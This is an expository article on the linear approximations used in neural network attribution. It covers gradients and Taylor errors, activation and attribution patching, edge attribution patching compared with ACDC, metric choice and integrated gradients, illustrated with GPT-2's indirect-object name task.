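# Linear approximation in neural network attribution: gradients, Jacobians, their errors and corrections

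## Gradients, Jacobians and Taylor's theorem in a transformer

Attribution methods divide the credit for one output of a neural network among the parts of the network or of its input. Many of them use linear approximation. They replace the network near one input or internal state with the linear function tangent to it at that point, and use the slopes of that function to measure each part's importance. These slopes are derivatives, which the software that trains networks already computes quickly, so a linear method can score every part of a large model with about as much computation as running it a few times. The scores can be inaccurate because a slope describes the response to a very small change, while the questions people ask (what would the output have been if this part had been given a different name?) usually involve a large one.

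### What a transformer computes

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from transformer language models. Such a model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. For example, GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and represents each position as a vector of 768 numbers.

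Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called that vector the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a learned vector that the model looks up for the token, and every layer only adds to it. The state after layer $\ell$ is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier components wrote, or, in the form that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives,

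$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell')},$$

where $c$ runs over the components of a layer: its attention heads and one MLP.

An attention head carries information from earlier positions to the current one. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, is the attention score $s_{ij}$. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

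$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}},$$

and the head adds $W_O\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, with $W_O$ a fourth learned matrix. Queries and keys settle which positions the information comes from; values settle what the information is.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It computes $W_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, GELU in GPT-2. The outputs of $g$ are the activations of the layer's neurons. Before a head or an MLP receives a vector from the stream, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and rescales the result with learned constants. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector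 once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get logits, one number per vocabulary token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Most of this is matrix multiplication and addition. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note that layer normalization also becomes a matrix multiplication plus a constant if $\sigma$ is treated as fixed. If the attention weights were fixed too, and $g$ were a straight line, the path from embeddings to logits would be a single matrix, and derivatives would describe it exactly. All of a linear method's errors on the logits therefore come from the attention weights, the function $g$ or the division by $\sigma$.

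### Two prompts and one number

A small grammatical task recurs throughout this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The mean difference across 100,000 examples was 3.56, and the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. This test is lenient because it only compares the two names. The mean probability of the correct name was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit that uses the same task as its benchmark, reports 79.7% accuracy.

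Finding which components carry information about the answer requires a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made one by replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This changes the right answer to "John". Length, grammar and setting stay the same, so comparing the two runs can locate the parts of the model that track who is giving the drink. The comparison can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts.

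The logit difference suits linear methods better than the probability of "Mary" does. Apart from the last normalization, it is the dot product of the final residual stream with one fixed vector, the unembedding row for "Mary" minus the row for "John", so each component that writes to the stream adds its own amount. It also equals the difference of the two log-probabilities, because the softmax denominator cancels, and anything that raises both logits equally has no effect on it. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. They also warn that the logit difference can mislead. A model on the swapped prompt probably favours "John" strongly, so an intervention that only damages the model will lower the "John"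 logit and look like a step towards "Mary".

### Gradient, Jacobian, Hessian

The derivatives are easiest to see on a function small enough to check by hand. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \ln x_1 + x_1x_2 - \sin x_2$$

at the point $(2,5)$, where $f = 11.652$. The gradient is the vector of partial derivatives, one for each input:

$$\nabla f = \left(\tfrac{1}{x_1}+x_2,\; x_1-\cos x_2\right) = (5.5,\; 1.716).$$

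Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $f$ by about 0.055. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the point moves:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} -1/x_1^2 & 1 \\ 1 & \sin x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & -0.959 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal 1 comes from the product $x_1x_2$ and means that the slope in $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. A transformer has many such products, including query times key and attention weight times value.

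The Jacobian of a function with several outputs is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of those outputs. If we added $x_1x_2$ as a second output after $f$, the Jacobian at $(2,5)$ would have the rows $(5.5, 1.716)$ and $(5, 2)$. For a linear map $x \mapsto Ax$, the Jacobian is $A$ at every point.

The chain rule says that when one function feeds another, their Jacobians multiply. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves it by substituting one approximation into the other. With $v$ a small change of the input $w$, and $o(\|v\|)$ standing for terms that shrink faster than $v$ does,

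$$g(f(w+v)) = g\big(f(w)+J_f v+o(\|v\|)\big) = g(f(w)) + J_gJ_f\,v + o(\|v\|).$$

In a transformer each attention or MLP step has the form $x \mapsto x + F(x)$, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of $F$. Two steps in sequence give

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1,$$

with one term for each route through the network: past both steps, through one of them, or through both.

### One backward pass, or many

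Let the metric $M$ be the single number whose change we want to explain, such as the logit difference. Because $M$ is one number, the last Jacobian in the chain is a single row. If we multiply from that end, each step multiplies a row by a matrix and gives another row, so we never have to multiply two large matrices. This is the backward pass, or reverse-mode differentiation. In the example, it starts with the value 1 at the output and works back to the inputs. The input $x_2$ affects $f$ through the product and through the sine, which contribute $2$ and $-\cos 5$, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1.716. The same pass gives 5.5 for $x_1$.

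The backward pass also computes the derivative with respect to every intermediate value (in the example, the logarithm, the product and the sine). In a transformer, these values are the activations. Training needs only the gradients for the parameters, but Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that one can keep the gradients for the activations instead, and a single pass then covers all heads, neurons and positions.

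According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, computing a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much work as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a higher estimate, often about four to five times. In a benchmark with 50 input variables, reverse mode took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the function. Forward mode, which propagates derivatives from the inputs and needs one pass per input, took 7.69 times as long, and numerical differencing took 28.63 times as long. Reverse mode uses extra memory because the intermediate values have to stay available until the backward pass reaches them.

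This efficiency depends on the function having a single output. A function with $m$ outputs needs $m$ backward passes for its full Jacobian, one per row. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian from one residual-stream vector to the final one takes 768 backward passes. Forward mode takes just as many passes, because it builds the matrix one column at a time and there are 768 inputs. The Hessian of $M$ with respect to such a vector is also $768 \times 768$, but multiplying it by one chosen vector takes only a second backward pass.

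### Taylor's theorem

Fix a prompt and pick a component, meaning any part of the network whose activation one can replace. Call its activation $a$ and treat $M$ as a function of $a$ alone: the prompt and everything upstream stay as they were, and the rest of the network recomputes from whatever value one supplies. Let $a'$ be a replacement and $\delta = a'-a$ the displacement. Taylor's theorem then reads, in the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*,

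$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The true effect of the replacement is $\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$, and the first-order term $\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$ is its linear estimate. The second-order term accounts for the gradient's change along $\delta$, assuming the rate of change stays what it is at $a$. The remainder $\Phi$ is the rest of $\Delta$. If the Hessian changes by at most a constant times the distance moved, $\Phi$ is at most a constant times $\|\delta\|^3$. GELU and softmax are smooth enough for this, and so is normalization as long as the variance stays away from zero.

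The function $f$ from above shows the terms at work, starting from $(2,5)$:

| Displacement $\delta$ | True effect $\Delta$ | Linear estimate | Second-order term | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3.720 | 3.608 | 0.099 | 0.013 |
| (2, 2) | 17.077 | 14.433 | 1.582 | 1.062 |

The linear estimate is off by 3% for the short displacement and by 15% for the one four times as long. Taylor's theorem guarantees that the relative error approaches zero as $\delta$ does, provided the gradient along $\delta$ is not zero. It doesn't give the error for the particular $\delta$ produced by swapping one name for another, whose size is determined by the model.

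### Activation patching, the exact measurement

One can also measure $\Delta$ directly instead of approximating it. Activation patching, as Zhang and Nanda describe it, does this in three runs. The first run processes the clean prompt ("John gave") and saves its activations. The second processes the corrupted prompt ("Mary gave") and records the logit difference. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its saved clean value, recomputes everything downstream, and measures how much the logit difference changes. Zhang and Nanda divide this change by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no effect and 1 means that this one replacement restored the full preference for "Mary".

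One can also patch corrupted activations into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an AND gate, whose output needs both of two components. Restoring only one component in the corrupted run doesn't recover the output, but corrupting either one in the clean run destroys it. With an OR gate, restoring either component recovers the output, and corrupting only one has no effect.

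Patching takes one forward pass per component. The example sentence has 14 tokens, and the first nine have zero displacement because they are the same in both prompts. For a single pair of prompts, patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at the other five positions takes 720 passes, and patching each of its 36,864 neurons there takes 184,320. Nanda calculated that patching the 1,200 heads of the larger GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. This is about 30,000 times as much computation as attribution patching, which uses the linear estimate for every component at once.

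Patching gives the exact value of $\Delta$ for one component and one pair of inputs, but that value may not reflect the component's importance. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three heads that chiefly copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. The results also depend on the choice of corrupted input. Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to the embeddings and swapping names picked out different sets of heads on this same task. A linear estimate that matched $\Delta$ perfectly would have both problems.

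### How the linear methods differ

Linear methods all use the first-order term but differ in how they use it, including the point at which they take the derivative. For example, the AND gate can be written as the product $a_1a_2$, whose gradient is $(0,0)$ in the corrupted state $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ in the clean state $(1,1)$. A component can therefore look irrelevant when the gradient is computed on one prompt and essential when it is computed on the other.

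Attribution methods also differ in the vector that multiplies the derivative. Gradient-times-input uses the input itself, which estimates, with the sign reversed, the effect of setting the input to zero. Attribution patching uses the difference between the activations on two matched prompts, so it estimates the effect of changing the name rather than the effect of removing the whole activation.

Some methods average derivatives before multiplying by them. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs, and the Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many prompts. Other methods hold $\sigma$ or the attention weights fixed at their forward-pass values. This makes the network closer to linear, so derivatives approximate it better, but the result omits any effect that works by changing $\sigma$ or the attention weights.

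## Multiplying one gradient by a displacement: gradient-times-input and attribution patching

The simplest linear methods multiply one gradient by one displacement. Gradient-times-input, which goes back at least to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), scores each input $x_i$ of a function $f$ by $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed at Anthropic in early 2022, scores an internal activation by its gradient times the change in that activation between two prompts. Both compute the linear estimate $\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$, with different displacements $\delta$.

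### Gradient-times-input as a step to zero

If we replace the input $x$ by zero, the displacement is $\delta=-x$. The first-order Taylor approximation is then

$$f(0)\approx f(x)-\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)-f(0)\approx\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The terms of the last sum are the gradient-times-input scores. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) therefore classifies the method as a first-order Taylor attribution with a baseline of zero. The baseline is the reference input against which a method measures attributions.

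For some networks the approximation is exact. The ReLU nonlinearity returns $\max(z,0)$, so $\text{ReLU}(kz)=k\,\text{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $k$. Matrix multiplication scales in the same way. In a ReLU network without biases (added constants), a factor $k$ on the input therefore passes through every layer, and $f(kx)=kf(x)$. More generally, a function with $f(kx)=k^pf(x)$ is homogeneous of degree $p$. Euler's theorem follows if we differentiate both sides with respect to $k$ and set $k=1$:

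$$x\cdot\nabla f(x)=p\,f(x).$$

With $p=1$ the scores sum to $f(x)$, which is the whole change in $f$ from the origin to $x$ because $f(0)=0$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves the same result for ReLU networks without biases. In such a network, shrinking the input towards zero multiplies the input of every ReLU by the same positive factor, so no unit switches on or off and $f$ is linear on the segment from the origin to $x$.

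The theorem covers only the sum of the scores. Take $f=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(3,1)$, where $f=2$. The scores are 3 and −1, which add up to 2. But setting $x_1$ alone to zero lowers the output by 2, not by its score of 3, because the ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs.

With a bias, even the sum of the scores can be wrong. At $(2,2)$ the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-3)$ has the value 3 and the gradient $(1,2)$, so the scores are 2 and 4. Their sum is 6, twice the real change from the zero input, because the unit switches off at $(1,1)$, halfway to the origin, and the gradient at $(2,2)$ doesn't reflect this. If the bias were $+3$, the output would fall from 9 to 3, and the scores would correctly sum to 6. The bias therefore makes the sum wrong only if some unit switches between the input and the baseline. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* corrects the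 total by adding a term for each bias, the bias times its own gradient, which in the first case gives $6-3=3$. The total then equals the output, but the method doesn't divide the −3 between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Euler's theorem also explains why the scores don't sum to the output in parts of a transformer. Many newer models have gated MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input entry by entry after passing one of them through a smooth nonlinearity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the nonlinearity with a constant factor $s$, which leaves $s\odot W_{\text{gate}}x\odot W_{\text{up}}x$, where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This function has degree 2, so the scores sum to twice the output. Layer normalization has degree 0, ignoring the small constant in its denominator, because scaling the whole vector leaves the result unchanged. The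 scores for the entries of the final residual stream therefore sum to zero, even when the model strongly prefers "Mary" to "John".

Other attribution methods reduce to gradient-times-input under similar conditions. *Not Just a Black Box* gives the example of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their weighted contributions. In ReLU networks it gives the same scores as gradient-times-input, provided the proportions include the biases. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) has a broader result for smooth models. Any method that satisfies axioms of sensitivity and linearity, and also completeness (attributions sum to the change in the output between baseline and input), equals gradient-times-input plus a remainder that vanishes if the model is linear.

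The method also works on internal activations. Nanda multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, which estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero and needs only one prompt. This quickly picked out many of the heads that matter for the task with "Mary" and "John". It probably also picked out heads that detect that a name should come next, since removing an attention weight removes everything it contributes. Heimersheim and Nanda remark that zero has no special meaning for an activation, which makes it an arbitrary reference value.

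### Attribution patching in three passes

Attribution patching replaces zero with the activation from a matched prompt. Nanda starts from the corrupted prompt ("Mary gave") and estimates the effect of restoring each clean activation:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation $a'$.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save every activation $a$ and compute the metric $M$.
3. Run one backward pass from $M$ on the corrupted prompt and save the gradient $\nabla M(a)$ for every activation.
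4. For each component, compute the dot product $\nabla M(a)\cdot(a'-a)$.

The last step takes negligible computation. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many components there are. For the example sentence, patching every head of GPT-2 small at each of the five positions from the changed name onwards would take 720 passes, or about 180 times as much computation. Patching every neuron at those positions would take about 46,000 times as much. One run of the procedure covers both heads and neurons. Nanda admits that these comparisons are somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 144 passes, and then patch only the heads that mattered position by position.

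Because the estimate is linear, a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Scores from different layers can't be added this way. If a head in layer 7 feeds one in layer 8, part of the second head's displacement comes from the first, and the sum would count that part twice.

### Where the estimates were accurate

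Nanda tested the method on the name task in GPT-2 small by plotting the estimated effects against exact ones. The two agreed well for the outputs of individual heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP. The estimates were bad for that MLP and the whole residual stream at a position.

Normalization explains much of the failure on the residual stream. Let $x$ be the stream after layer normalization has subtracted the mean, $r$ its length and $u=x/r$ its direction. Up to constants, normalization returns $u$, and its Jacobian is

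$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=\frac1r\left(I-uu^{\top}\right).$$

The estimate drops the part of a displacement parallel to $x$ and divides the perpendicular part by $r$. This causes little error when patching a single head, because the head's output is small compared with the residual stream and two unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular. The error can be larger when patching the whole stream, because the displacement is large and much of it can be parallel to $x$.

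Nanda had expected nearly perfect estimates close to the final layer, where little more than a normalization and a matrix multiplication remains. A short calculation shows how large the error can be even there. Suppose the final streams on the two prompts have equal length and directions $u$ and $u'$ at an angle $\theta$, and let $d$ be the fixed vector that turns a direction into a logit difference. Suppose also that this difference is $-c$ on the corrupted prompt and $+c$ on the clean one. Swapping the streams changes it by $2c$. The linear estimate is

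$$d\cdot(I-uu^{\top})\,u' = d\cdot u'-(u\cdot u')(d\cdot u)=c\,(1+\cos\theta).$$

At 60 degrees this is three quarters of the true effect, and at 90 degrees it is half. Nanda suggests treating the normalization factor as a constant, which is reasonable only if the model doesn't use that factor to compute anything.

A second problem also arises in earlier layers. The residual stream carries many features at once, and later heads multiply some of them together (a query with a key, for example). Exact patching of the whole stream can capture these interactions, but a first-order estimate omits them.

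The first MLP needs a different explanation. Nanda believes that in GPT-2 small this layer mostly extends the embedding, and that later layers read its output rather than the token itself. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so the points between the layer's outputs for "John" and "Mary" correspond to no token, and the gradient at one name may have little relation to the metric's value at the other.

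The error in a linear estimate is sometimes useful. GPT-2 small has backup heads that copy the name when the usual heads fail. According to Nanda, their responses mostly cancel over the full step from the corrupted to the clean activation but are large partway through it. A linear estimate is therefore likely to flag these heads, although patching a single component exactly shows little effect.

Nanda recommends attribution patching as a first search, followed by exact patching of the highest-scoring components. The exact patching catches inflated scores with a few extra forward passes, but a component whose score is far too low never gets checked. On the name task, Zhang and Wang found that head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect but ranks 27th because its estimate is 4.4 times too small. A search that checked the top 20 would have missed it. Zhang, Zheng and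 Wang (2026) report in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in an example on GPT-2. They also warn that a large estimated effect doesn't imply a large error, so checking the top of the list may not remove the largest errors.

The name task also seems to be one of the easier cases. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. It was 15–22% on the name task and 42–69% on factual recall, in five models each. Besides testing a different task, the factual prompts used a random token instead of a matched word, which may produce larger displacements.

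### From components to edges

Scores for components don't show which component passes information to which. For that, one can patch an edge: the contribution of one component's output to another component's input. The input of a component $v$ is a sum over everything written earlier to the residual stream,

$$x_v=\sum_{u}z_u,$$

where $u$ runs over the embedding and all earlier components and $z_u$ is the output of $u$. Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ means replacing $z_u$ by $z_u'$ in this sum while every other component still receives the old $z_u$. The input $x_v$ then moves by $z_u'-z_u$. The gradient with respect to the edge equals the gradient with respect to $x_v$, because the edge enters by addition. This gives the edge attribution patching (EAP) score

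$$(z_u'-z_u)\cdot\nabla_{x_v}M.$$

The gradient here must include only the effect that passes through $v$. Nanda suggests imagining a separate copy of the residual stream that feeds only into $v$, and differentiating with respect to that copy.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head. Exact patching needs one forward pass per edge. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass in total, because each score combines one of a few hundred output differences with one of a few hundred input gradients, and a matrix multiplication computes all the scores. The scores of all edges into $v$ add up to the linear estimate for replacing its whole input. One can also score a component by adding up the absolute scores of its edges, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes, so that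 positive and negative scores don't cancel.

Nanda tried a version of this on the name task and recovered some of the known connections. For example, heads that detect repetition sent information about the repeated name to the value input of head 6 in layer 8. That head then influenced the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output.

### The comparison with ACDC

Researchers use edge scores mainly to find circuits, subsets of components and connections that carry out one behaviour. An earlier method, Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), patches the model's edges one after another and removes those that barely affect the metric, with a new forward pass for each measurement. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) compared ACDC with a much simpler procedure, which computes the EAP score of every edge, sorts the edges by absolute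 score and keeps the top $k$. They took the gradient on the clean prompt, so their scores estimate how much a corrupted activation would damage the answer, whereas Nanda's estimate how much a clean one would repair it.

Syed and colleagues used three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. The name task and Greater-Than both ran on GPT-2 small. In Greater-Than, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In the third task, a small attention-only model completed Python docstrings. They varied $k$, plotted the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included, and compared the areas under the curves. EAP had the largest area on the name task and Greater-Than. On docstrings, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence as its metric.

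On the name task, EAP scores separated the known circuit from the rest of the model fairly well. Their standard deviation was 0.140 inside the circuit and 0.008 outside it, and only six edges outside the circuit scored beyond ±0.25. But the scores were poor approximations of the exact effects on the docstring task, where the model was small enough to check. A regression of exact effects on EAP scores had a slope of 0.531 and an $R^2$ of 0.27.

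Scatter alone could produce the slope that Syed and colleagues read as evidence that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The product of the slopes in the two directions equals $R^2$, so a regression of EAP scores on exact effects would have a slope of $0.27/0.531\approx0.51$. By the same reasoning, that slope would mean EAP makes effects look about half as large as they are. The two sets of scores have almost the same spread but differ on individual edges.

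Some edges have inflated scores. For the edge with the highest score, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric rose steeply at first, then curved over and ended only slightly above its starting value. The other outlier edges they examined showed the same curve, and all of them start at the embeddings. They attribute this to mixtures of two embeddings being unusual inputs for the model, and Nanda gives a similar explanation for the first MLP. They also improved the result on docstrings by running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept, and they recommend using EAP first and then ACDC.

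### Circuits found later

Hand-made circuits are imperfect references, and a circuit can resemble one without reproducing the model's behavior. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They replaced every activation outside the circuit with its corrupted value and measured the fraction of the model's performance that remained. On the name task, EAP circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores rose above 0.8. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet … are"), EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP and kept many heads that had no inputs in the circuit. EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient over several points, matched or improved on EAP's faithfulness on every task.

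EAP did better in a larger test, the interpretability benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). *MIB* measures the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over circuit sizes from almost no edges to all of them, so the best score is zero.

| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
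| Attribution patching of components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The benchmark's result on the name task probably differs from that of Hanna and colleagues because of circuit size. Circuits with more than a tenth of all edges make up nine tenths of the range the benchmark averages over. Hanna and colleagues looked at circuits of at most 2,000 edges, about 6% of the total, where a few badly scored edges do far more damage. The two studies also corrupted the prompts differently.

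On Qwen, the approximation oddly beats the exact measurement. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching even separated circuit edges from the rest less well than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect), while EAP reached 0.73. They suspect that exact patching did poorly because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. They also point out that both methods score each edge alone, while a test of a circuit corrupts thousands of edges together. Under either explanation, EAP's good results on this benchmark are weak evidence that its scores approximate the exact effects. Components score poorly partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing edges, so circuits of whole components are always large.

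### The choice of metric

Every score depends on the gradient of $M$, so an unsuitable metric can make them all inaccurate. For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words and gives "Mary" a probability of 0.99 on the clean prompt and 0.01 on the corrupted one. The logit difference is then 4.60 and −4.60 respectively. If a patch moves the logit difference all the way from one value to the other, and everything before the logits is linear, any error comes from the metric. The table gives the absolute value of each change.

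| Metric | True change | Estimate, gradient on clean prompt | Estimate, gradient on corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 9.19 | 9.19 | 9.19 |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 4.60 | 0.09 | 9.10 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| KL divergence from the clean output | 4.50 | 0 | 9.01 |

The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit difference is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of "Mary", so it is close to zero when the model is confident and right. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the log-probability as its metric, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt, and notes that the estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero. In the two-word model, the small slope shrinks every component's score on a given prompt by the same factor, so the ranking within that prompt stays the same. But when scores are averaged over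 prompts, those with $p$ near 1 contribute little. With a full vocabulary, the ranking within a prompt can also change, because the log-probability of "Mary" depends on all the other tokens, and components that affect whether the next word is a name also receive credit.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It suits any task, since one can always compare the patched model's output with the original, which is why the developers of ACDC recommended it. It is useless for EAP with the gradient on the clean prompt, because KL divergence is never negative and is exactly zero when nothing has changed. The clean prompt is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero for every activation in the model, so every score is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate metric for each task. Hanna and colleagues could use KL divergence with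 EAP-IG because it also takes gradients at points between the two prompts. Starting from the corrupted prompt would also avoid the zero, but the estimate would be twice the true size, as the last column of the table shows.

Nanda recommends the logit difference when there are two candidate answers, and the logit or log-probability of the correct answer otherwise. He advises against probabilities even for exact patching. The logit difference can still increase when a patch only damages information about the wrong answer, for instance when the model processes the two prompts differently. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum, the model seems to look up the two landmarks at different tokens. Patching one token then brings in information about Paris, while patching the other only damages the information about Rome, but both raise the logit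 of "Paris" relative to that of "Rome".

The metric can also be a quantity inside the model, such as the activation of a single neuron or a head's attention to one word. Nanda expects estimates to get worse with more nonlinear layers between the patched component and the metric, so a metric in the middle of the model should give more reliable scores for the layers just before it.

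## Averaging gradients along a path: integrated gradients

A single gradient can miss a large effect completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x).$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and the input $x=2$, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so the linear estimate is 0. The function is saturated at 2, meaning that it is flat around that input although a larger change to the input would alter the output. (Attention weights close to 0 or 1 saturate too.) The gradient at the baseline is 1 and the two points are 2 apart, so using that gradient gives an estimate of 2, twice the real change.

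The average slope gives the right answer. From 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is $\tfrac12$, and $\tfrac12\times2=1$. Sundararajan and colleagues turned this average into integrated gradients, an attribution method for any number of inputs.

### Definition, completeness and cost

Let $F$ be the network, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. Integrated gradients averages each partial derivative along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies the average by the change in that input:

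$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

As with gradient-times-input, the scores measure the change from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, so they account for $F(x)-F(x')$, the negative of the true effect of replacing $x$ with $x'$. If the gradient is constant along the line, the formula reduces to the gradient times the displacement.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $\varphi(t)=F(x'+t(x-x'))$ for the output along the line. By the chain rule, $\varphi'(t)=\sum_i(x_i-x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, with the derivatives taken at the point $t$. Integrating both sides gives

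$$F(x)-F(x')=\int_0^1\varphi'(t)\,dt=\sum_i\text{IG}_i(x).$$

A ReLU network has kinks where the derivative doesn't exist, but the line normally crosses them at isolated points, which add nothing to the integral. When the input and the baseline differ in a single entry, completeness means that entry's attribution equals the whole change in output, even if a unit is saturated.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

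$$\text{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x_i')\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\tfrac km(x-x')\Big).$$

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass, which give the gradient for every input. With $m=1$, the only point is $x$ itself, so the method reduces to using a single gradient. For the one-unit function above, the sum gives 0 with one point, 0.8 with five and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so nonlinear. By completeness, the scores should add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, so if their total isn't close to that, the sum needs more points.

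### What completeness leaves open

Passing this test shows only that the numerical integration worked. Completeness fixes the total for a given baseline, and many sets of scores have the same total.

The baseline can change the result entirely. If we measure the one-unit function from 1 instead of 0, the score of $x=2$ is $f(2)-f(1)=0$. Both scores are correct, because the output rises by 1 between $x=0$ and $x=2$ but doesn't change between $x=1$ and $x=2$. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and whose output is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. The baseline must contain no signal because tiny adversarial changes to a picture of something else can also bring the output near zero, and the scores would then partly reflect those changes. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the input has zero displacement and scores zero,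 even if the network relies on that pixel being black. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use embeddings of all zeros. No token has such an embedding, but they argue that training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance.

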